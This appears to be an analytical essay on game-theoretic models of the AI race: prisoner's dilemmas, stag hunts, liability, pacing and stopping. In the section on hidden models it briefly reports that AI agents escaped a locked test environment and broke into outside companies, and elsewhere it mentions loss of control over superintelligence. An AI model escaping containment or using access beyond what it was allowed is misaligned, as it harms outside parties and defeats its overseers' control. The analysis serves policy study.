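In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − *p*. Until then, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress. If *p* is 0.9, they can expect nine rounds of these returns. Suppose each country must fix its pace at the start. With *c* at 30, accelerating against a baseline rival loses 14 when AGI arrives. If the faster country earns an extra 2 in each round before then, it gains 18, which outweighs the loss. Abraham and colleagues observe that cooperation is easier when the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime. In commercial AI, the faster pace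 seems more likely to bring better returns, because new models quickly take revenue from old ones.

Cooperation does much better if the countries can react to each other. Suppose each keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. Cheating now brings a head start of only one round, while the full cost *c* still follows. If ordinary returns are equal at both speeds, restraint holds when

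*c* > (1 − *p*)G.

With *c* = 10, the single game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, if *p* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.6 and neither country should cheat. If AGI is 70% likely to arrive in the current round (*p* = 0.3), the right-hand side is 11.2 and both should cheat. The same two countries could therefore cooperate for years and stop when AGI is close. Cooperation also requires each country to notice cheating within a round.

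In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Root finds that the outlook improves once the model includes existential risk that accumulates over time, which could give the two states a reason to cooperate.

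### Why leaving the race gives no protection

The closest a firm can come to pausing alone may be to leave the market. Leaving would protect it from bankruptcy in a war of attrition, but not from a rival's runaway AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model on this difference. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

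In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A disaster would strike a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

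In an invented example, six equal firms compete to build AGI. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and a disaster, which has a probability of 14%, is worth −9 to everyone. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.86 − 1.26 = −0.4. A firm that stays in has a one in six chance of winning and expects about −1.12. If it leaves and the other five create the same danger, it expects −1.26. So it stays, although all six would be better off if AGI were never built.

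This offers an innocent explanation for why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A firm that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance and may gain little safety. A rule that slows everyone leaves its relative position unchanged. If common safety rules cut the risk in the example from 14% to 8%, each firm's expected payoff would rise from −1.12 to about −0.57, so a purely selfish firm should support them. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the UChicago Harris account. But a firm that wanted rules to burden smaller competitors would say the same things. The model shows that the calls for regulation could be sincere, but the specific rules a firm asks for may be better evidence of whether they are.

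Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to more safety and less speed, because its rivals respond by slowing down. In chicken, by contrast, a player gains by committing to keep going. Their finding qualifies the claim that racing pays whatever rivals do, because a firm's best speed depends on its rivals' speed, even though it may want to take part in the race regardless.

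Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it increases the risk of disaster only when the market is above the critical size. In a smaller market, the extra resources can leave room for safety work, so restricting access to computing power could do harm if only a few firms remain. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that are left. Mergers can help because they leave fewer firms competing, and a public AI project that puts safety first can help because private firms would respond with more caution.

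In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a large enough subsidy to a single developer can achieve any desired level of safety, because a developer with a commanding lead can take precautions and still win. The policy also leaves no competitor able to check that developer.

Pressure to race can also come from sources other than rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three parts of the hurdle that determines whether firms race: discounting (the preference for profits now over profits later), the danger each firm creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Discounting would affect an impatient firm even if it had no rivals.

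### How the cost of disaster cancels

The economist David Tan gives the argument its starkest form in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to having an AGI they could deploy. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. A safe AGI is worth *V* in total, of which the follower gets a share *s*. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability q the system causes a disaster that costs each player D, written here as a positive number. The leader can then expect

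(1 − q)(1 − *s*)*V* − qD − I,

and the follower can expect

(1 − q)*sV* − qD.

The term qD appears in both lines, because the follower suffers the disaster as much as the leader does. A player choosing between the two roles subtracts one line from the other, and the disaster drops out. Leading is better than following whenever

*V* > I / [(1 − q)(1 − 2*s*)].

However terrible the disaster, it doesn't affect this threshold. It does affect whether leading is worth anything at all. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only if

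*V* > (I + qD) / [(1 − q)(1 − *s*)].

Tan calls the values of *V* between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a player deploys first even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from coming second.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so *s* = 0, with I = $100 billion and q = 0.2. If D is $1,000 billion and AGI is worth $300 billion, the leader has an expected loss of $60 billion (240 − 200 − 100) and the follower has an expected loss of $200 billion. Each would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if neither deployed. The next table gives the thresholds for different disasters, in billions of dollars. The last column gives the AGI value above which deployment gives the two players a combined gain.

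| Cost of disaster to each (D) | Leading beats following above | Leader expects a gain above | Both together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 2,000 | 125 | 625 | 1,125 |
| 4,000 | 125 | 1,125 | 2,125 |

Every extra $1,000 billion of damage widens the suicide region by $250 billion. The players still race in exactly the same circumstances, but in more of them they expect to lose by racing.

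A more likely disaster deters racing somewhat, even where a larger one does not. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first threshold rises from $125 billion to $200 billion, because a player is less likely to end up with a prize.

Tan expects a limited accident, or "warning shot", to change little for the same reason. It might persuade both players that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect who deploys. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a policy version of the argument about Washington and Beijing, in which each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first.

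Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player puts its own risk of causing disaster at 15% and its rival's at 20%, it expects leading to reduce the danger by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05D. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is $2,000 billion, the premium is $100 billion, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value to forestall its rival. Here a greater fear of disaster does make players race sooner. Two players who each believe they are the safer one can't both be right. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

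### Liability and a shared prize

Since the shared cost cancels, one remedy is a cost that falls on the leader alone. Suppose that a leader whose system proves unsafe must pay a liability K on top of its share of the disaster. With *s* = 0, leading beats following only if

*V* > (I + qK) / (1 − q).

To stop every deployment that harms the two players taken together, this threshold must equal the one in the table's last column, (I + 2qD)/(1 − q), which requires K = 2D. The leader's own loss of D doesn't reduce the liability needed, because the follower would suffer it as well, so the liability has to cover both players' losses in full. With three players, the same reasoning would require 3D.

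Because nobody could collect a fine after the end of the world, Tan proposes that developers post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. No company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan concedes, so the rule suits severe accidents that people would survive. For larger accidents, collateral below that amount would still raise the threshold somewhat.

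The proposal may require less collateral than the formula suggests. In the formula, the leader loses K only with probability q, but a developer that deployed without a certificate would lose its collateral for certain, so collateral of 2qD would have the same effect. With D at $1,000 billion and q at 0.2, that is $400 billion instead of $2,000 billion, which is still enormous but on the scale of the industry's own spending.

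The other remedy is to make second place less painful. Sharing the prize reduces the gap between leading and following, and the leading threshold reaches the last column of the table when the follower's share is

*s* = qD / (I + 2qD).

This is 40% when D is $1,000 billion and 47% when it is $4,000 billion. At exactly half, neither player wants to go first at any value of *V*, since the follower gets as much as the leader and doesn't pay for deployment. Tan regards this excess caution as a useful margin of error. It could also leave each player waiting for the other to pay for a system that was safe enough to use.

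The legal form would be a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extreme profits from AI. But the argument for racing assumes that AGI would make its owner powerful enough to dominate everyone else. In that case nobody could force the owner to keep the promise, and a rival that foresees this will race as before. If courts or other states could still enforce the clause, then coming second would be less bad than the argument assumes, even without the clause.

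*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the surplus the race generates, that would speed up safety research. As this research lowers *q*, the technology becomes less dangerous, so deployment is worthwhile at a lower value of *V* and the suicide region shrinks.

### When restraint changes the odds

Tan compares leading with following, so the player's alternative to deploying is always that its rival deploys at once, with a system just as dangerous. The cancellation depends on both parts of that assumption. Let *y* be the probability that the rival deploys if this player does not, and q′ the risk that the rival's system would cause a disaster. If the winner takes everything and the two get nothing when neither deploys, deploying beats holding back when

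*V* > [I + (q − *y*q′)D] / (1 − q).

The term in round brackets is what the player's own deployment adds to the chance of disaster. It is zero when the rival is certain to deploy and equally dangerous, and D then disappears. Otherwise D comes back. With I at $100 billion and q at 0.2 as before, the thresholds in billions of dollars are:

| Added chance of disaster | D = 1,000 | D = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
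| None | 125 | 125 |
| 2 percentage points | 150 | 225 |
| 10 points | 250 | 625 |
| 20 points | 375 | 1,125 |

The second row applies if the rival is 90% likely, rather than certain, to deploy. The last row applies if the rival would never go first, and its thresholds are the same as for a player with no rival. This is also why Tan's model and the RAND study seem to disagree. Tan explains that the RAND study covers countries that haven't yet chosen their pace, while the suicide region applies to a race already under way. Tan analyses only the case in which the rival accelerates, where the cost in the RAND study also cancels out.

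The comparison between leading now and following now also ignores what the players could gain by waiting together. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, and the risk q after τ years is e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.2, the risk falls from 20% after eight years to 9% after twelve. Tan leaves the question of when best to deploy for future work.

Even a small effect on the danger can give a player reason to leave. In the example with six firms, leaving beats staying if it lowers everyone's risk by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If each firm contributed equally to the 14% risk, its exit would remove 2.3 points, so a selfish firm would leave. If the disaster were ten times worse, a reduction of 0.16 points would be enough. The cancellation is thus least reliable when D is largest, because a small change in the odds multiplied by a huge D can outweigh any prize. When D is extinction,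 Tan's argument supports racing only if a player is almost sure that its restraint would not lower the risk.

A small laboratory far behind the leaders might reasonably believe that racing pays whatever its rivals do, but a leader has less reason to. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner with a comfortable lead pauses even while the laggard races, because most of the danger came from the frontrunner's own speed. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the claim for states as well, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest because it raises the risk of nuclear instability and undermines safety research. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that fear only the loss of their own profits, and find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. They note that restraint would be easier still for firms that also cared about the harm to society.

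Those who believe in the saviour premium would answer that their restraint worsens the odds, because a less careful rival would take their place. This argument depends on how laboratories' safety standards compare, which each laboratory judges in its own favour. It also justifies only enough speed to stay ahead of the less careful rival.

Some of the harm from an accident falls mainly on the company responsible, which may lose customers and face official intervention. OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved in the autumn, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Such private losses don't cancel out, and they may explain why firms are more willing to pause briefly over small dangers than Tan's model suggests they would be to stop over large ones.

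When a rival's failure is survivable, coming second can even be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their systems are technically similar, but can also make them wait too long, as each lets the others experiment first so that it can learn from their mistakes.

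## The claim that firms would stop if their rivals stopped

Several leaders of the AI race have said they would like everyone to slow down together. If they would also keep to a pause once their rivals had stopped, the race is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which everyone races and one in which everyone stops. Stopping here means halting capability growth or slowing it to a pace that safety work can match.

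At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" might help society get AI right, but said it would require coordination. Amodei wished for five to ten years before AI could do everything people can, although he expected it in one or two. When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. Asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined, Hassabis said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

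Transformer concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. The same is true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a player would do if its rivals had stopped and it could carry on, and the question to Hassabis didn't cover that choice.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, reprinted in full in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says only that society "may need the option to buy time", which does not commit its signatories to a pause. One OpenAI employee who signed it was "not in favor of stopping", while another, Leo Gao, thought that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but based on LinkedIn staff numbers, only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's appear to have signed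 by the day of its release.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out which steps Anthropic would take alone. The company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the rate of progress would have to wait for coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. A player in a stag hunt might behave this way, doing alone what makes its rivals more confident and making the rest conditional on what they do.

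### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

In the model with payoffs for winning, losing and disaster, a lone racer expects (1 − q)W + qD, and a joint pause is worth 0. Since D is negative, let |D| be its size. A player whose rival has paused will pause too if

q|D| > (1 − q)W.

The two sides are equal at the crossover

q\* = W / (W + |D|).

Below q\*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that losing is bad enough for both players to prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Above q\*, it is a stag hunt. The threshold q\* is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so their estimates would be at or above q\* even with the nine-to-one ratio.

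L doesn't appear in the formula because a player doesn't lose the race in either of the outcomes it compares. A lone racer is certain to finish first, and a joint pause has no winner. Fear of losing, however strong, therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, Axios quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". In the model, this amounts to predicting that China will race and setting L very low. That gives the United States a reason to race if China races, but not if China stops.

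L does affect how confident a player must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. The next table shows the confidence required, calculated from the formula for *m* with W = 1 and D = −9.

| Risk of disaster (q) | Rival's win is half as good as one's own (L = 0.5) | Rival's win is as bad as one's own is good (L = −1) | Rival's win is five times as bad (L = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 69% | 90% | 96% |
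| 15% | 30% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 8% | 26% | 51% |

Just above the crossover, a joint pause is an equilibrium, but slight doubt about the rival is enough to end it. The pause can withstand much more doubt as the risk grows. It can also withstand more between rivals who could accept each other's victory. Amodei argued at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two could work it out. The crossover is the same for both pairs of rivals, but at a 20% risk a player in the first column needs 17% confidence that the rival will pause, while one in the last column needs 71%.

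The formula also assumes that a joint pause is worth nothing. If a pause is worth R instead, the crossover is (W − R)/(W + |D|). Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If that makes a pause worth 0.5, the crossover falls from 10% to 5%.

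But a pause would also delay any cures that AI makes possible. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei writes that he feels a personal urgency about AI's potential in medicine. Someone who valued a pause at −0.5 because of the lives lost during it would race alone until the risk reached 15%.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and point to three dangers that follow.

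One danger is war, because a rival that expected such a weapon to cancel its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible on the scale required. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, in which case the racing state's victory is far from assured.

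The state might also lose control of the system it built, since a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its maker's too. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have unprecedented power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider incompatible with democratic checks and balances.

A state has to avoid all three dangers to win, so an 80% chance of avoiding each would give it only a 51% chance of success. Racing alone would then be worthwhile only if the loss from failure were at most about 5% larger than the gain from victory.

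The assumption about survival strengthens their conclusion. A state that wants only to be safe gains little more from victory than from a joint pause, so its W is small even if it is terrified of losing. With W at 0.1 and |D| at 9, the crossover is about 1%. States that race purely for defence are therefore in a stag hunt almost by definition. A state that wants dominance has a larger W. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which would mean more than safety from attack.

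The argument is less convincing on how states would come to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would look different from civilian AI and play no part in the wider economy. That describes a secret military programme better than the present race. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude, the model it sells, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, so an inspector would have to separate the product from the work on its successor.

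The researcher Katja Grace argues on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. In her example, a room full of champions play chess with great determination when all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. People cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, but both justifications work only if going fast is the best move for a selfish developer.

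The Trojan horse image also suggests that a firm might do well to stop even if its rivals continue. In the payoff table, a second racer adds no danger, so joining a race always beats staying out. But a city that pulls in its own horse creates a new danger, even if its enemies have already pulled in theirs. If that danger is large enough, the city should leave its horse outside whatever the others do.

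### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a leader that pauses while its follower catches up. They also show when two firms will keep to a safe pace together. Each firm's speed lies between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Its hazard rate is then λ, which may increase with how far the firm is above the threshold.

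A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *a* and a rival with capability *b* earns profits at the rate

e^(α*a* − β*b*).

Here α measures how much the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so only the danger gives them a reason to slow down.

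Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms race in every situation. In the pacing profile, two equally capable firms race while below the threshold and then advance in step with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader plays its best response.

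The condition for pacing to beat racing is easy to derive when the hazard is constant. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, each earns 1 a year, and both discount future profits at a rate *r*. If they pace for ever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, and each firm is worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If they race for ever, profits grow at α − β but may end at any moment, so each firm is worth

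1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings. If α − β is 0.25 and *g* is 0.5, it is 0.125, which as a hazard rate means about a 12% chance of disaster in a year. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

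Below this boundary, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. A firm that races forever earns at least the joint-racing value whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would earn from pacing.

Firms can get stuck in a race that both dislike only if the effective hazard is no higher than a higher boundary, (1 − *g*)α. If a leader at the threshold faces a rival that always races, slowing from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so β doesn't affect the comparison. When the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader prefers to slow down for a while, so the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

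Between the boundaries, both profiles are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. This middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. With α at 0.75, β at 0.5, *g* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.3, it runs from 0.125 to 0.375. Pacing from the threshold is then worth 5.7 years of current profit to each firm at any hazard rate, and the other values are:

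| Hazard rate per year | Which profiles are equilibria | Value of joint racing, in years of current profit | Longest joint pause that equally capable firms would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Racing | 6.7 | None |
| 0.13 | Both | 5.6 | 6 weeks |
| 0.15 | Both | 5.0 | 6 months |
| 0.20 | Both | 4.0 | 15 months |
| 0.40 | Pacing | 2.2 | 29 months |

The last column applies to firms that are already above the threshold. While they wait for safety to catch up, their profits stop growing and their existing systems remain dangerous. At a hazard rate of 0.20, they will wait up to 15 months, which is enough if they have overshot the threshold by about seven months of full-speed progress. If they have gone further, they prefer to keep racing. Two firms that would have kept to a safe pace if they had started in time may therefore refuse to pause later, even though the formulas for their profits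 and the danger are the same.

The leader's decision depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do after drawing level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the threshold slows down while a rival just behind it catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down too, the example's formulas give the leader about 7% more. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival doing the same is above about 17%.

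### Threats, promises and the chance of disaster

In both profiles, firms respond only to current capabilities and the state of safety. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on past behaviour, such as racing for ever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to permanent racing at every capability level they will pass through. If they foresee a stage at which racing will become the better choice, they can't sustain permanent pacing now.

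When risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, the only equilibrium outcome starting from a tie at the threshold is that the firms race forever, even if they can make elaborate threats and promises.

At higher risk, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster in every equilibrium. Because a disaster ruins both firms, a firm that pauses can count on its rival to protect the rival's own survival. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum value. The rival can anticipate that guarantee and secure a slightly better one for itself earlier, and repeating the argument raises the minimum further. If too much danger built up by a given date, the firms' average value would fall below the minimum, so no equilibrium can be that dangerous. The chance of disaster by that date is at most 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the largest accumulated hazard consistent with the guarantees.

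This limit holds only if *g* is above one half and the discount rate is above α, so it doesn't cover the example in the table. If firms are more patient, strategies that depend on the past can even make the race more dangerous than pacing would. When *r* + λ is less than α and both profiles are equilibria, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden models

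AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only after deployment. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can react, and it can keep that lead afterwards.

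If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag. If it is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing can survive any lag, because a secret race would be too dangerous even for the cheater. If it is between these two values, and stays below (1 − *g*)α at every distance from safety, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers in the table, that maximum is about six weeks at a hazard rate of 0.13, seven months at 0.15 and 21 months at 0.20.

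Both firms racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, however high the risk. If two equally capable firms are racing, one that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators would therefore be useful even before any agreement on speed. But its openness would reassure rivals only about Anthropic, which would still need similar access to them. Even with that access, the evidence might arrive too late, or a rival might not act rationally on it.

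The events of 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that unreleased models are harmless. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that secretly races bears the added risk before it earns anything from its lead. That makes cheating less tempting than the game-theoretic model implies, although the honest firm is also in danger before it knows its rival has cheated.

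### Why firms might keep racing anyway

In the middle region, the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms reach. That depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Public statements may help by changing those expectations, but if every firm adds that it can't stop first, the statements also confirm each firm's fear that the others won't.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive without necessarily ending the race. When *g* is higher, firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace, but racing also becomes safer because a racing firm pulls away from the safety threshold more slowly. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the second effect keeps the racing equilibrium from disappearing. In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, when *g* is one half, the hazard must rise by about 7.5 per unit of distance to rule out the racing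 equilibrium. As *g* approaches 1, the required increase falls towards 4 but never below it.

Decision-makers may also have different payoffs from those the argument needs. If a government considers victory as good as disaster is bad, its crossover is a 50% risk of disaster, and few estimates are that high. President Trump's reason for refusing to slow down was that the United States was ahead, not that China would refuse to stop. He sounds more like a player who would keep racing even if the rival paused.

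Firms' leaders may fear a catastrophe more than their firms' profit calculations reflect. A firm that counts only its own lost profits gives a catastrophe no more weight than a bankruptcy. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over five years is a hazard rate of about 0.02 a year, far below the 0.125 at which pacing becomes profitable in the example. A board that maximises profit should therefore keep racing even if every rival has stopped, though an executive at the same company who gives human survival its full weight may be in a stag hunt.

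## Can a stop be seen in time and trusted?

A firm that would stop if its rival stopped still has to learn that the rival has stopped, and believe it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model both difficulties. Two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same constant speed. Each chooses when to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, at a hazard rate that depends only on the leader's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

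In the same economists' pacing model, firms can slow down and speed up at will, and a system above the safety threshold is dangerous even if nobody improves it. The assumptions of *Racing to Ruin* instead suit a danger that comes from developing AI rather than using it. Recent experience partly supports those assumptions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of how the company prepared its Astra model, warns that a misaligned model with strong hacking skills could do harm both during internal development and after release, so the danger would not end when development stopped.

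### When each firm sees the other stop

Suppose each firm learns immediately when the other stops. Going a little further raises all of a firm's later profits by some percentage but also puts them at risk. The firm gains by continuing as long as its profits grow faster than the hazard rate.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the leading firm's final technology always lies between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would stay at the level both have reached, which is the most optimistic view it could take of its competitive position. In an earlier version of the paper, they described this as a firm that always believes, mistakenly, that its rival is about to stop. The floor is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from its starting level.

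The proof of the ceiling uses backward induction, which works from the last decision to the earlier ones. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and one stops. The other now faces a rival that really is frozen, and at the ceiling the best reply to a frozen rival is to stop too. Each firm can foresee this, so it knows that if it stops at the ceiling, its rival will see the stop and follow. If it carries on instead, it loses by going further even in the best case, where its rival stays put. So it stops, and neither firm passes the ceiling. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each knows that those remaining will see its stop and reason in the same way, down to the last one.

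The floor depends on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. Under that assumption, the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a market. A firm with technology *a*, facing a rival with technology *b*, earns a prize proportional to e^(0.3*a*) multiplied by its market share, which is

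e^(γ*a*) / (e^(γ*a*) + e^(γ*b*)).

The number γ measures rivalry. If it is 0, the firms split the market equally whatever they do. If it is 1, a lead of one unit gives a firm 73% of the market. The hazard rate at level *x* is 0.2e^(0.4*x*), so it starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 units.

For two level firms, advancing raises a firm's profit at the rate 0.3 + γ/2. Setting this equal to the hazard rate gives the ceiling:

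*x* = 2.5 ln[(0.3 + γ/2) / 0.2].

A monopolist already has most of the market, so its profit grows more slowly, at the rate 0.3 + γ/(e^(γ*x*) + 1). The chance of disaster in the table comes from adding up the hazard along the way.

| Rivalry (γ) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 45% | 58% |
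| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

Two firms that could bind themselves to a common limit would choose 1.0 in every row. If they advance together, their shares stay the same, so only the growth of the prize matters. With γ at 1, perfect observation ends the race, but well past the limit both would have preferred. The chance of disaster is then 44–78%, compared with 22% at that limit. Even with flawless inspection, the firms would therefore still have a reason to agree on a limit.

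When rivalry is strong enough, one firm may do better by stopping early. With γ at 2, if one firm stops at 3.0, its rival stops at about 3.5, whereas two firms that stayed level would continue to 4.7. The first firm loses market share, but falling behind reduces what its rival can gain from further progress, which shortens the period of danger. In this example, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms stop at different points like this when γ is above roughly 1.8. At γ = 1, both firms stop at the ceiling in the corresponding equilibrium.

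A larger market can make firms stop sooner, as it does in another of their examples, where progress lowers production costs. Firms in a larger market already have wide margins, so a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to their profits, while the danger is the same.

### When the news arrives late

The backward-induction argument works only if the rival sees a stop and responds immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next add a delay. After a firm stops, its rival finds out at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still advancing or has already stopped.

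During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and it still faces the danger from its rival's work. This example measures the loss using the form of profits in the pacing model, e^(α*a* − β*b*), with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a constant hazard rate λ of 1 and a discount rate *r* of 0.1, where time is in years. Because λ is greater than α, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. The table gives the value to a firm of three courses of action, in years of current profit.

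| Course | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

If the rival stops when the news reaches it, stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26ω / (ω + 1.35).

This equals the value of racing forever when

ω = *r*α / (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here. If news travels more slowly than that, racing forever sustains itself. Each firm races because the other does, and the disaster is then only a matter of time. An immediate joint stop is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes endless racing possible without making it inevitable.

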